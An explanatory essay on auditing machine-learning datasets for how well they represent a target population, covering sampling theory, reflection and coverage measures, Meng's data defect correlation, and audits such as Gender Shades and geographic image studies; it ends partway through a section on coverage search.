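# Auditing training data for representation of the whole population: sources, collection and benchmark reliability

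## What a training set is supposed to represent

Most AI systems in use today learned what they do from examples: photographs, recordings, medical records, pages of text. A program adjusts its internal settings until its outputs fit the examples, and the result is a model. The examples nearly always come from only some of the people on whom developers will later use the model, and models often work worse for people whom the examples leave out or describe wrongly. A dataset audit is a way of catching this. It is a documented check of a dataset's sources, collection, make-up and labels against a stated purpose. (Labels are the recorded answers that a model learns to predict, such as "benign" or "malignant".)

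Developers usually split their data into three parts. The model learns from the training data. Developers compare versions of the model on the validation data and pick one. They hold back the test data until the end, then use it to estimate how often the finished model will be wrong on new cases. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a scoring rule that many teams use to evaluate their models.

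Testing on held-out data catches a model that has merely memorised its examples, but it doesn't reveal gaps in the collection. Developers usually split the data at random, so the training, validation and test sets all have the same gaps. If almost nobody in the collection is over 80, almost nobody in the test set will be either, and a high test score is no evidence that the model works for people over 80. In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, Chasalow and Levy (2021) warn that the usual use of the word "representative" hides this problem. Researchers apply it to a test set that resembles the dataset it came from, but readers can easily think it means the test set resembles the world outside that dataset.

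### From the population to the label

An audit starts from the target population, meaning all the people or cases on which developers intend to use the system. Developers choose this population, and their choice can change after the dataset is finished. HAM10000, a set of skin-lesion images widely used to build and compare cancer classifiers, came from Australia and Austria. *Predictive Representativity* (Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues, 2025) used images from Bogotá to test classifiers built on HAM10000. A Colombian clinic that adopted such a classifier would be using it on people whose images had no chance of being included in the dataset.

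Developers almost always collect data from a sampling frame (the list, place or platform that supplies it) rather than directly from the target population, and they tend to pick a convenient frame. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) cites a review of medical AI studies that used American patients. Of those studies, 71% drew on patients from California, Massachusetts or New York, and 34 states supplied no patients.

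Then some of the people on the frame refuse, or never answer. If their chance of entering the data is related to the thing that researchers want to measure, the resulting error is selection bias. Chasing more people does not reliably cure it. Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem (2009), in *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response*, describe a Dutch household survey of 1998 for which official registers held the right answers. In the full sample, 12.1% of people received a social allowance. After a month 47.2% of the sample had responded, and among them the figure was 10.5%. Interviewers carried on for a second month and pushed the response rate up to 59.7%, and the figure slipped to 10.4%. For people with a foreign-born parent it went from 12.9% to 12.5%, against 15.0% in the sample. (In the second month interviewers telephoned anyone who had a listed landline, which may be part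 of the explanation.)

Finally, labels can be biased, meaning that errors in the recorded answers differ systematically between groups. Morales-Forero and colleagues note that late and missed diagnoses of skin cancer are a particular problem for people with darker skin. If a dataset takes its labels from such diagnoses, it records a missed melanoma as a harmless mole, and the model learns the mistake as the right answer. Even when the labels are correct, a model can score well by recognising one hospital's scanner if most of the cancers in the dataset came from that hospital. A feature like this, which predicts the label in the dataset but not reliably in use, is called a shortcut.

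After data have been collected, it can be hard to tell at which step people were left out. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* polled more than 10 million people, received 2.4 million replies, and predicted that Alfred Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt with 57% of the vote. Roosevelt won with 62%. The textbook explanation is that the magazine reached too many wealthy Republicans because it took names from its subscriber list, car registrations and telephone books. *Sample representation in the social sciences* (Kino Zhao, 2020) mentions a rival explanation, that the error came from the people who did not reply. Settling such a dispute requires provenance, the record of where data came from, who collected and altered them, and on what terms.

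### Several meanings of one word

Developers who want to reassure readers on these points tend to say that their data are representative, but the word has meant quite different things. Bethlehem (2009) recounts in *The rise of survey sampling* that investigators in the second half of the nineteenth century, influenced by the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet and his "average man", studied typical people and avoided extreme ones. Anders Kiær, the head of Norway's statistical bureau, broke with this approach in 1895. He wanted a sample to be a miniature of the country, with its variety in the right proportions. For one survey, his enumerators had 120,000 forms to fill in and were told to visit well-to-do and poor-looking houses as well as middle-class ones.

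In 1934 the Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman applied the word "representative" to the sampling method rather than the sample. On his account, the method must select people at random, in a way that lets the researcher work out how far off the estimates are likely to be. A random sample need not look much like the population. The US National Comorbidity Survey, which came about as close to random selection as a survey of its size can, ended up 47.5% male in a country that was 49.1% male, and according to Zhao its researchers gave the men's answers extra weight to compensate. *On design-unbiased algorithmic Machine Learning* (2026) extends Neyman's idea to the choice of training sets.

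The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller catalogued the uses of "representative sample" in four papers published in 1979 and 1980. Schouten and colleagues cite three of these papers and count nine uses, while Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard list six from the first two. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard added two categories and checked which categories AI researchers relied on when introducing new datasets. They read 108 papers from the datasets track of NeurIPS 2021, a large machine-learning conference, and 32 from ICCV 2021, a computer-vision conference. A paper could fall into several categories.

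| Use of "representative" | What the author is telling the reader | NeurIPS 2021 | ICCV 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | The data are good (no reason follows) | 9% | 6% |
| Selective forces | Something did, or did not, steer certain cases in or out | 38% | 22% |
| Miniature | Groups have the population's proportions | 14% | 31% |
| Typical or ideal case | These examples stand for their kind | 13% | 13% |
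| Coverage | The variety of the population is in there | 61% | 84% |
| Reference to sampling | Here is how we chose the data | 100% | 94% |
| Synthetic copy (new in 2022) | Artificial data stand in for real data | 17% | 16% |
| No notion (new in 2022) | Nothing on the subject | 2% | 3% |

In the survey, which describes practice in 2021, authors claimed coverage far more often than they claimed the right proportions. At NeurIPS, this may be partly because the organisers recommended a documentation form whose question about representativeness gives geographic coverage as its example. The survey also counts what authors wrote, which is weak evidence about their data. One team said of its Wikipedia passages that "it's representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information", and did not elaborate.

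In *Position*, Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024) reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose makers had presented them as more diverse, from papers published up to September 2022. Only 52.9% came with an explicit reason for wanting diverse data. Of the 21 whose makers had sampled the "real world", 13 lacked information about who collected the data, where and when, so an auditor could not have checked them against any population.

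Usage has still not settled. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) repeats the complaint that readers often cannot tell which definition of diversity a paper uses. *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) counts a training example as representative if it contains many of the features that are most common in its dataset. This criterion is sensible for trimming a large dataset, but it does not show whether the dataset resembles any population.

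### Reflection, coverage and typical examples

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard propose replacing the catalogue with three measurable concepts. A dataset has reflection if its groups have the same shares as in the target population. Coverage concerns variety, which for an audit means having enough examples of every relevant group, whatever the group's share of the population. The third concept is the typical example that stands for its group, such as the average member of a cluster. It is of little use in an audit because a set of typical cases omits the unusual people an auditor is looking for.

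To measure reflection, one compares two distributions. A popular method is the earth mover's distance: picture the dataset and the population as two piles of soil, and work out the least labour that would turn one pile into the other. A distance of zero is a perfect match. For coverage, one of the measures they suggest is the Shannon entropy of the group shares,

C = −Σ sᵢ log sᵢ

where sᵢ is the share of the dataset that belongs to group i. Entropy is zero when everybody belongs to one group and highest when all groups are the same size. The population's shares appear nowhere in the formula, so where groups differ in size no dataset can have perfect reflection and the highest entropy at once. (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard tested what each choice costs in an experiment with US census records.)

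The formula also omits the number of records, which seems the more serious gap. A dataset of thirty people, ten from each of three groups, gets the top score, though ten may be far too few to learn from. *Explanatory Debiasing* (2025) defines coverage as a minimum number of examples for each subgroup, which is closer to what an auditor needs.

Somebody has to decide which groups matter, and the number of groups grows quickly as attributes are combined. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard divided their census records by two sexes, nine racial categories and three age bands, which gave 54 cells, and they stopped there to keep the cells from getting too small. Groups that combine two or more attributes, such as women over 70, are called intersectional groups. A dataset can have the right number of women and the right number of people over 70 but hardly any women over 70.

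HAM10000 may meet one of the two concepts but not the other. Its images of lighter skin outnumber those of darker skin by about 20 to 1. Morales-Forero and colleagues suggest that this might roughly reflect the source population, for which they cite a ratio of 22 to 1. (That figure seems to compare melanoma rates per person, so the two ratios are less comparable than they appear.) All five of their classifiers were nonetheless worse at detecting malignant lesions on darker skin than on lighter skin. The test set had only 167 images, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

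### The political claim

"Representative" is also a political word, and Chasalow and Levy argue that it keeps its political associations when used in statistics. A political representative stands for other people, and one reason to accept this arrangement is that the representative resembles them. Calling data "representative" therefore suggests both that the estimates are sound and that nobody has been excluded, though the evidence may support neither claim.

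In the 1930s, George Gallup advertised his opinion polls both as science and as miniature electorates that gave the common man his voice back. But the historian Sarah Igo, on whom Chasalow and Levy draw, suggests that his early polls included too few African Americans, immigrants, women and poorer people, partly because these groups did not fit the pollsters' idea of a likely voter.

*Middletown* (1929), Helen and Robert Lynd's bestselling study of Muncie, Indiana, is a starker case. The Lynds wanted a city "as representative as possible of contemporary American life". They asked its schoolchildren whether the white race was the best on earth, and left Black pupils' answers out of the tally. Much of the public read the book as a portrait of the nation. No sampling formula would have revealed the problem, because the Lynds had decided who was typical before they tallied any answers.

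A group can also appear in a dataset in exactly the right proportion and have no control over what others do with its records, and a drive to collect more data on a neglected group can turn into surveillance of it. Chasalow and Levy conclude that "representative" can "rarely stand alone". A writer who uses the word should at least state whom the data represent and in what respect.

### A city and four ways to audit its data

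In an invented city, 70% of adults belong to group A, 25% to group B and 5% to group C. A developer wants to use a model on all of them and has a training set of 20,000 records, with 16,000 from group A, 3,800 from group B and 200 from group C.

The set lacks reflection, since A has more than its share and the other two groups have less. It has coverage if 200 records are enough to learn from. The counts don't show whether they are, how the records were collected, or whether the labels for C are as accurate as those for A.

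Auditors who favour reflection would restore the city's proportions, so that what holds in the data also holds in the city. Those who favour coverage would find more people from group C, even if that distorted the proportions. Others put little trust in head counts and would test what a model learns from the records, looking for shortcuts and for an accuracy gap, the difference in a model's error rate between two groups. Some would judge the data first by their provenance, because they think good numbers cannot make up for records gathered carelessly or without permission.

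These people disagree partly about facts, such as whether more records from group C would close the accuracy gap and whether adding them would reduce accuracy for A and B. It is also unclear whether anyone can count the groups when the records do not mention them, as in HAM10000, or whether an outsider can audit a dataset that has billions of items or that its owner will not show. Anyone who relies on test scores also has to ask whether benchmarks have reliability (the same result when the measurement is repeated) and construct validity (a score that measures the quality it is supposed to measure). This applies to benchmarks of fairness as much as to benchmarks of accuracy. Two practical questions are what the law requires a developer to check and who checks the developer.

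## The case for matching the population's proportions

Survey statisticians hold that a sample can stand for a population only if the collector chose people at random, or knows how the selection departed from random and corrects for it. Auditors who take this view compare a dataset's proportions with the population's because a mismatch is a sign that something other than chance decided who was included. They treat a match as weaker evidence, since the people chosen from each group may still be unrepresentative of it.

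### From a magazine's poll to random sampling

The *Literary Digest* could have seen that its 1936 poll was off. Its final report, which the teaching website History Matters reprints, gives 1,293,669 votes for Landon and 972,897 for Roosevelt, "neither weighted, adjusted, nor interpreted". The editors wrote that Landon's share looked too high in Massachusetts and Rhode Island, but printed the figures anyway. About 51% of respondents said they had voted Republican in 1932, when only about 40% of voters had, according to the online textbook publisher Runestone Academy. To correct for this, the magazine could have counted each 1932 Republican as a little under 0.8 of a person and each 1932 Democrat as about 1.2. These weights would have put Roosevelt ahead, though the estimate would still have been far off.

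The poll's size did not correct its error. George Gallup surveyed only 3,000 people to predict what the magazine would find, and arrived at 44% for Roosevelt, according to DePaul University's *Forecasting the 1936 Presidential Election*. The magazine's own figure, from millions of replies, was 43%.

The theory behind the statisticians' view is two years older than the poll. At the time, many statisticians thought that random selection was no better than purposive selection, in which the researcher picks units whose averages match the population's on a few known characteristics and trusts that other characteristics will match too. Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani had used purposive selection to choose 29 of Italy's 214 districts from the 1921 census, because officials were about to destroy the original sheets and wanted to keep a sample.

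Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, showed that this method works only under special conditions. Matching on birth rates, for example, gives the right average income only if certain conditions hold, chiefly that income has a linear relationship with the birth rate. Neyman plotted the two for the Italian districts and found that the relationship was far from linear. The districts were also too big. Neyman compared choosing 30 large units instead of 3,000 small ones to staking £100 on one bet instead of spreading it over a hundred.

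Neyman recommended dividing the population into groups, called strata, and choosing at random within each. The estimates are then right on average whatever the population is like, provided the sample includes every stratum. The researcher can also calculate a confidence interval, a range produced by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of samples, such as 95%. Purposive selection offers neither guarantee because it does not choose at random.

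This theory does not always call for a miniature of the population. If a researcher wants to measure one thing as precisely as possible, the best number of units to take from stratum i is

mᵢ ∝ MᵢSᵢ

where Mᵢ is the number of units in the stratum and Sᵢ is the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the quantity within it. Varied strata deserve extra units. But a sample tuned to one question can be worse than a proportional one for another question, so Neyman advised proportional shares when nobody knows what the data will be used for. Developers who assemble a general-purpose training set are often in that position. Modern samplers also accept unequal chances of selection, as Chasalow and Levy explain, as long as they know the chances and can use them as weights. Somebody who had a 1-in-100 chance of selection then stands for 100 people.

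### Comparing a dataset with a census

This kind of audit starts with a precise definition of the target population, such as all adults living in a city or all patients a hospital treats in a year. The auditor then needs a reference source that counts those people, such as a census or the hospital's full patient register. The source has to use the same categories as the dataset and be recent enough to trust.

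The auditor can put the difference between the two into one number, the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is group i's share of the dataset and qᵢ is its share of the population. The distance is the fraction of the dataset that would have to switch groups for the proportions to match. It runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 when the dataset and the population have no group in common. In the invented city, group A has 80% of the records and 70% of the adults, B has 19% and 25%, and C has 1% and 5%, so the distance is ½ (0.10 + 0.06 + 0.04) = 0.10.

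The auditor should measure the distance for intersectional groups as well as for single attributes. Suppose that women over 70 make up 11% of the population but 2% of the dataset, that men over 70 are overrepresented by the same nine percentage points, and that the overall share of women matches the population's. The distance is then zero for sex and zero for age, but 0.18 for the two together.

As with the census records, the groups soon get too small. According to Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, researchers who tried to balance the demographics of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, could balance only one attribute at a time.

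In *The Global Representativeness Index*, Hadfield and Konya (2026) turn the distance into a score by subtracting it from 1, and supply world population figures for comparison. They tried the index on Global Dialogues, an online survey about AI that recruits roughly 1,000 people at a time from about 60 countries. The survey's average score over seven waves was 0.99 for gender alone and 0.34 for country, gender and age together. Part of the shortfall is due to sample size, since there are 2,699 such combinations and even a perfectly allocated sample of 1,000 could score only about 0.79.

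The World Values Survey was larger, averaging about 57,600 people per wave, but it did worse. It scored 0.20 on the same combinations because it reached fewer countries. That score seems a fair way to judge whether the survey represents the world, but it would be a poor reason to distrust the survey's findings about a country it did cover.

The index depends on its reference figures, and the religious data behind one of its main comparisons date from 2010. Hadfield and Konya point out that a high score does not guarantee unbiased estimates, because the respondents in each group may not be typical of it. They also propose using the index to audit training datasets, but they have tested it only on surveys.

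### Reweighting the city's records

Once the auditor has found a mismatch, the developer can reweight the records or collect more. A group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the dataset.

| Group | Share of city | Share of dataset | Records | Weight | Records after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80% | 16,000 | 0.875 | 14,000 |
| B | 25% | 19% | 3,800 | 1.32 | 5,000 |
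| C | 5% | 1% | 200 | 5 | 1,000 |

Weights matter in training because developers usually train a model to minimise its average error over the records. Weighting increases group C's share of that average from 1% to 5%, the share it would have if the developer could train on the entire city.

The cost is a loss of precision, because an accident in one heavily weighted record now counts five times. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen records that would give equally precise estimates:

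n / Σ (qᵢ² / pᵢ) = 20,000 / 1.19 ≈ 16,800

That is a modest drawback for estimates about the whole city. Estimates about group C alone still rest on 200 people, and weighting cannot add any. To match the city's proportions without discarding any records, the developer would need about 1,900 more from B and 940 more from C. These should be chosen as randomly as possible within each group, or they will introduce a new selection bias.

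The city's dataset scores 0.90 on the index, a score Hadfield and Konya label "excellent", although group C's share of the dataset is only a fifth of its share of the population. Small groups can barely affect the score. A dataset with nobody from group C would score 0.95 if A and B were in the right ratio to each other.

Hadfield and Konya recommend reporting the effective sample size next to the index, partly because it penalises under-representation more heavily. But they calculate it only over the groups that the dataset contains. If the developer deleted all 200 records from group C, the effective sample size would rise to about 19,200 and the index would fall only to 0.89. Another measure in their paper, the share of sizeable groups with at least one record, would catch the deletion, but a single record from group C would satisfy it. Publishing the ratio of shares for every group, as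 well as any overall score, is safer.

### Why millions of records can be worth a few hundred

The calculations so far have assumed that the people within each group are a fair selection. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) worked out exactly how much error results when people select themselves.

Take a population of N people. For each person, let G be the quantity of interest, such as 1 for somebody who plans to vote for a candidate and 0 for anybody else. Let R be 1 if the person is in the dataset and 0 if not. The average of R is then f, the fraction of the population in the dataset. The dataset's average of G equals the population average of R × G, divided by f. Subtracting the true average gives the error:

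error = avg(RG)/f − avg(G) = [avg(RG) − avg(R) avg(G)] / f

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of R and G, which equals their correlation ρ multiplied by their two standard deviations. Since R is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1−f)). Writing σ for the standard deviation of G, this leaves

error = ρ × √((1−f)/f) × σ

Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. It measures how strongly being in the dataset is correlated with the quantity being measured. The identity is algebraic, so it holds for any method of collection, as long as the recorded values are correct.

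Under random selection, ρ differs from zero only by chance, typically by about 1/√N for a population of N, so it shrinks as the population grows. This is why a random sample of 1,000 people can represent a town or a continent. When people select themselves, nothing makes ρ shrink, and for a given ρ the error grows with √N relative to that of a random sample of the same size.

To find how many random responses would do equally well, one sets the squared error equal to the variance of a random sample's average. The answer is approximately

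effective sample size ≈ f/(1−f) × 1/ρ²

Meng applied this to the 2016 US presidential election. The polls of the last few weeks had together reached, at a rough guess, 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. Checking a large election survey against the result suggested a ρ of about −0.005 for Trump supporters. With these values, the formula gives the 2.3 million responses an effective sample size of (0.01/0.99) × 40,000, or about 400 random responses.

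A correlation of only 0.005 arises if 0.95% of Trump's supporters respond to a poll and 1.05% of everybody else does. In a tied race, such a poll would put Trump on 47.5%. With 2.3 million responses, the usual formula would give a margin of error of less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the pollster would be almost certain of a wrong answer. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

A large dataset can still give a better estimate than a small random survey. Meng compares a 1% random survey in which 60% of people respond with administrative records that cover 80% of the population. The records give the better estimate unless their ρ, the correlation between being in the data and the value being measured, is more than about 26 times the survey's. If the records cover half the population, the threshold falls to about 13.

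The identity applies to AI because a model's error rate is an average, with G equal to 1 for each person the model gets wrong. Suppose that the invented city has a million adults, that a model is wrong about 10% of them, and that the test set includes 20,000 of them. If people whom the model gets wrong are slightly less likely to be in the test set, with a ρ of −0.005, the measured error rate will be about 9%. The usual 95% interval would run from roughly 8.5% to 9.4%, which excludes the true rate of 10%. A random sample of about 800 people would estimate the error rate as accurately as these 20,000 test records.

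Nobody can calculate ρ from the dataset alone, because R is 1 for everyone in it. The calculation also requires an outside source for the true population value.

### Three surveys and a count of vaccinations

*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys of American adults with official counts of first COVID-19 doses between January and May 2021.

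| Survey | Typical size | Recruitment | Weighted for education and race | Overestimate in mid-May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Invitations to active Facebook users | No | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Texts and emails to a random sample of households | Yes | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | Standing panel, recruited by post from a random sample of addresses | Yes | 4.2 points |

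The smallest survey was the most accurate, and its 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. In April, the 250,000 weekly responses from Facebook users were less informative than 10 random responses would have been. The official counts were imperfect because some states reported late, but if they were off by 5%, the Facebook survey's estimate would still have been at least 14 points too high.

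A comparison with the census would have revealed part of the problem. People with no education beyond high school were 39% of adults but 21% of the Facebook sample in a March wave, even after weighting. They were less likely to be vaccinated, so underrepresenting them pushed the vaccination estimate up.

The Household Pulse survey is stronger evidence that matching proportions may not fix data. Its raw sample had even fewer people with no more than a high-school education, at 14%, and weighting raised their share to 39%, exactly matching the population. The weighted sample also matched on race, but the survey still overestimated vaccination by 14 percentage points, most likely because the people who responded differed from those who did not *within* each group. Bradley and colleagues suggest political allegiance and rural residence as possible causes, neither of which the survey weighted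 for. The survey could also reach only the roughly 81% of households for which the Census Bureau had a phone number or email address.

Axios–Ipsos put more effort into recruitment, and lent tablets and internet access to panel members who had none. To separate the effect of recruitment from that of weighting, Bradley and colleagues reweighted one of its March waves using only age and gender, the main variables in the Facebook survey's weights. The overestimate was 2 points, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey at about the same time. Recruitment therefore seems to have mattered more than weighting, though the comparison is imperfect because Axios–Ipsos also worded its question differently. Two of three other small or medium-sized surveys they checked missed the official figure, so being small does not in itself make a survey accurate.

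### Data that nobody sampled

Critics object that most training data never came from a sample. Developers scrape photographs from websites, or reuse records that a hospital kept for treating its patients. Nobody had a known chance of selection, so true weights can't be calculated. Critics say that if survey statisticians are right, hardly any training set supports conclusions about a population, which makes the standard of little use.

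Statisticians can reply that the error remains even when nobody knows how the selection worked. Meng's identity applies to scraped photographs as much as to polls. A developer who cannot say how people entered the data can still describe the dataset, correct the visible imbalances, and make a weaker claim about everybody else. Bradley and colleagues add that once a survey is found to be biased on one question, researchers who use it for another should give readers a reason to believe that the second answer is unaffected. The same requirement seems reasonable for a reused dataset.

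A developer who cannot randomly sample the training data can still randomly sample the test data. Testing on a thousand people drawn at random from the target population, and followed up until most take part, would give an error rate with a credible margin of error. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a similar suggestion from medicine, that each healthcare provider should assemble a test set from its own patients. The developer could also use the small sample to estimate ρ for the large dataset and find out whether weighting had helped.

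This reply is stronger for testing than for training. The identity is about averages, and Meng left predictions about individuals to a later paper. A model trained on data with the wrong proportions can still work well for everybody if the same patterns hold in every group and the model has enough examples to learn them. The right proportions don't ensure that there are enough examples, either. A sample of 20,000 records that matched the city's proportions exactly would include 1,000 people from group C, and sampling theory doesn't show that 1,000 is enough for a model to learn from.

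## The case for enough data on every group

Developers usually train models for a low average error. Group C's records are 1% of the invented city's dataset, so a model could be wrong about all of them and still be 99% accurate. The model can learn about C from the records of A and B if C resembles those groups in whatever matters for the task. Otherwise, it has to learn the difference from C's own records, and there may be too few of them. Restoring the city's proportions in the dataset helps only up to a point, because a small group would still supply a small share of the records.

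Auditors who favour coverage therefore focus more on the number of records from each group than on the group's share of the data. To get about m records from a group that makes up a fraction p of the population, a collector who samples at random needs m/p records in total. Getting 400 records from a group that is 5% of the population takes about 8,000 records. If the group is one in a thousand, it takes about 400,000, and seeking out 400 members directly is usually much cheaper.

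The same reasoning applies to test sets, and the best-known case for coverage is about one.

### Gender Shades

Several companies sell software that labels a photographed face as male or female. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) first examined two face-analysis benchmarks that researchers used. IJB-A, a US government benchmark from 2015, had photographs of 500 public figures, and its makers had tried to make it geographically diverse. Adience had 2,194 people whose photographs were clear enough to label. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled the faces on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest), and counted types IV to VI as darker.

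Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of IJB-A, or 22 people. If a classifier got a third of them wrong, the margin of error on that figure would be about 20 percentage points.

Buolamwini and Gebru grouped faces by skin type rather than race because people of one race can have very different skin colours and racial categories vary between countries and over time. Default camera settings also tend to suit lighter skin, so skin colour could affect the photographs directly.

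They then built a new test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They picked Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden, whose parliaments had many women and whose populations are mostly near one end or the other of the skin-type scale. A dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the set, darker-skinned men 25.0%, lighter-skinned women 23.3% and lighter-skinned men 30.3%. The set covers these four groups, but it does not reflect any country's population.

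In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. The last column below is calculated by applying each system's error rates to a test set with IJB-A's mix of people.

| System | Overall error | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Overall error with IJB-A's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
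| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 5.1% |

If the test had used the older benchmark's mix of people, all three systems' error rates would have been less than half as high. Checking skin color and gender separately would also have hidden part of the problem. Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker-skinned people, and nearly all of those it got wrong were women.

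Picture quality is unlikely to be the whole explanation, even if the European portraits were sharper. The South African portraits, of 91 lighter-skinned and 346 darker-skinned people, were comparable in resolution, and all of Microsoft's errors in that set were on darker-skinned women.

The audit could not show what caused the errors, because none of the companies disclosed its training data. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may correlate with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in that data. If so, poor coverage was still the problem, but skin type was only a proxy for the underrepresented features.

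### After the audit

All three companies released new versions within seven months. In August 2018 researchers ran the same portraits through them. The gap in error rates between the best and worst of the four groups had shrunk from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Lighter-skinned men did no worse on this test than before, while results for the other groups improved. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not included, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men.

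This does not prove that better coverage fixes accuracy gaps. IBM and Microsoft credited more varied training data, but outsiders could not check what else had changed. The companies did not have the benchmark's portraits, but the 2018 paper described the benchmark in enough detail for them to build their own version and tune their systems to it. IBM built one and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while the re-audit found 17.0%. IBM had counted only the answers its system gave with at least 99% confidence.

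Gender labelling had improved, but other face software still made more errors on some groups. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested 189 algorithms, including ones that decide whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. In 2020 IBM left the face recognition market, and Microsoft and Amazon said they would stop selling the technology to American police, at least for a time.

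Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, audited five public face datasets and found that all five under-represented some combinations of age, race and gender. A small classifier they trained on UTKFace, one of the two best datasets, correctly labelled the gender of 55.0% of Black women, 83.0% of white women and 92.5% of Black men. The figure for Black women was 65.0% with FairFace, the other of the two, and 72.1% with a more balanced dataset that they assembled. However, they seem to have tested each model on images from its own dataset, so the three figures for Black women are hard to compare. These were small research models, and current commercial systems may do much better. Auditors can now also test on newer collections such as FHIBE, a face benchmark whose subjects gave their consent.

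### Photographs from a few countries

Researchers have audited where pictures come from as well as who is in them. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) identified the country of origin of about 2 million photographs in Open Images, a public collection. The United States supplied 32% of them, India 2% and China 1%. In ImageNet, the American share was about 45%. The researchers also asked people in Hyderabad to find pictures of bridegrooms from their own communities. A classifier trained on ImageNet tended to label the bridegrooms as chain mail.

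*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested six systems on Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household items from 264 homes in 54 countries. Accuracy was about 10% lower for households earning under $50 a month than for those earning over $3,500. One reason is that the same item can look quite different from one home to another. All six systems suggested food for a photograph of soap in a Nepali home. Another reason is that dataset makers usually searched the web in English and so missed photographs tagged in other languages.

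The accuracy gap between groups can widen as models improve. Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, tested 98 models on Dollar Street. As ImageNet scores rose, accuracy improved almost twice as fast for European homes as for African ones. The gap between them more than tripled from the weakest models to the best. On GeoDE, another worldwide collection, accuracy improved at similar rates across regions, so the widening may depend on which objects and homes are in the test. *STAMP* (2026) also reports larger gains for richer homes on Dollar Street.

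The newer datasets that developers use to train image models are also geographically unbalanced. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify the country from captions of 20 common things, such as houses and roads, in three of these datasets. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the captions that gave a location, Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. South America's share was 26.4% in Spanish captions, which suggests that collecting data in more languages would widen coverage.

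Counts like these depend heavily on method. More than half of the English captions gave no location. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, searched captions for the names of countries and cities and found Iceland most often, in a collection where Basu and colleagues had found the United States and the United Kingdom most often. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) shows a different problem. The captions in that audit mentioned China more than any other country, but only 23% of the images with those captions had a person in them.

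### Entropy as a measure of variety

An auditor who wants one number for the variety of a dataset can use the entropy of its group shares, which measures how hard it is to guess which group a randomly chosen record comes from. With natural logarithms, the city's dataset has an entropy of

−(0.80 log 0.80 + 0.19 log 0.19 + 0.01 log 0.01) ≈ 0.54

Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of groups, which is the number of equal-sized groups that would have the same entropy. The dataset has about 1.7 effective groups. A dataset that matched the city's proportions would have 2.1, and one split equally among three groups would have 3.

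If the developer deleted all 200 records from group C, the effective number would fall only from 1.7 to 1.6. Entropy, like the index of representativeness, barely changes when a small group is lost. Bahiru and colleagues divide the smallest group's share by the largest group's, which gives 0.0125 for the city's dataset and zero once C is gone. This ratio is more sensitive, but an auditor would still have to find out which group was missing.

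For records that are long lists of measurements with no group labels, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard describe a geometric measure. It treats each record as an arrow and calculates the volume of the shape the arrows span. The volume is large when the arrows point in very different directions and zero when one of them adds no new direction. An auditor can use the measure to compare samples of the same size, but not to determine how much of the population a sample covers.

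### Searching for groups with too few records

Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018), in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, have the auditor choose a minimum count and let a program list the groups that fall short. The difficulty is the number of groups. A group's definition can either specify an attribute or leave it open ("women of any age"), so an attribute with c values allows c + 1 choices. The number of possible patterns is

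(c₁ + 1) × (c₂ + 1) × … × (c_d + 1)

where d is the number of attributes. Ten two-valued attributes give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 patterns, of which 2¹⁰ = 1,024 specify all ten.

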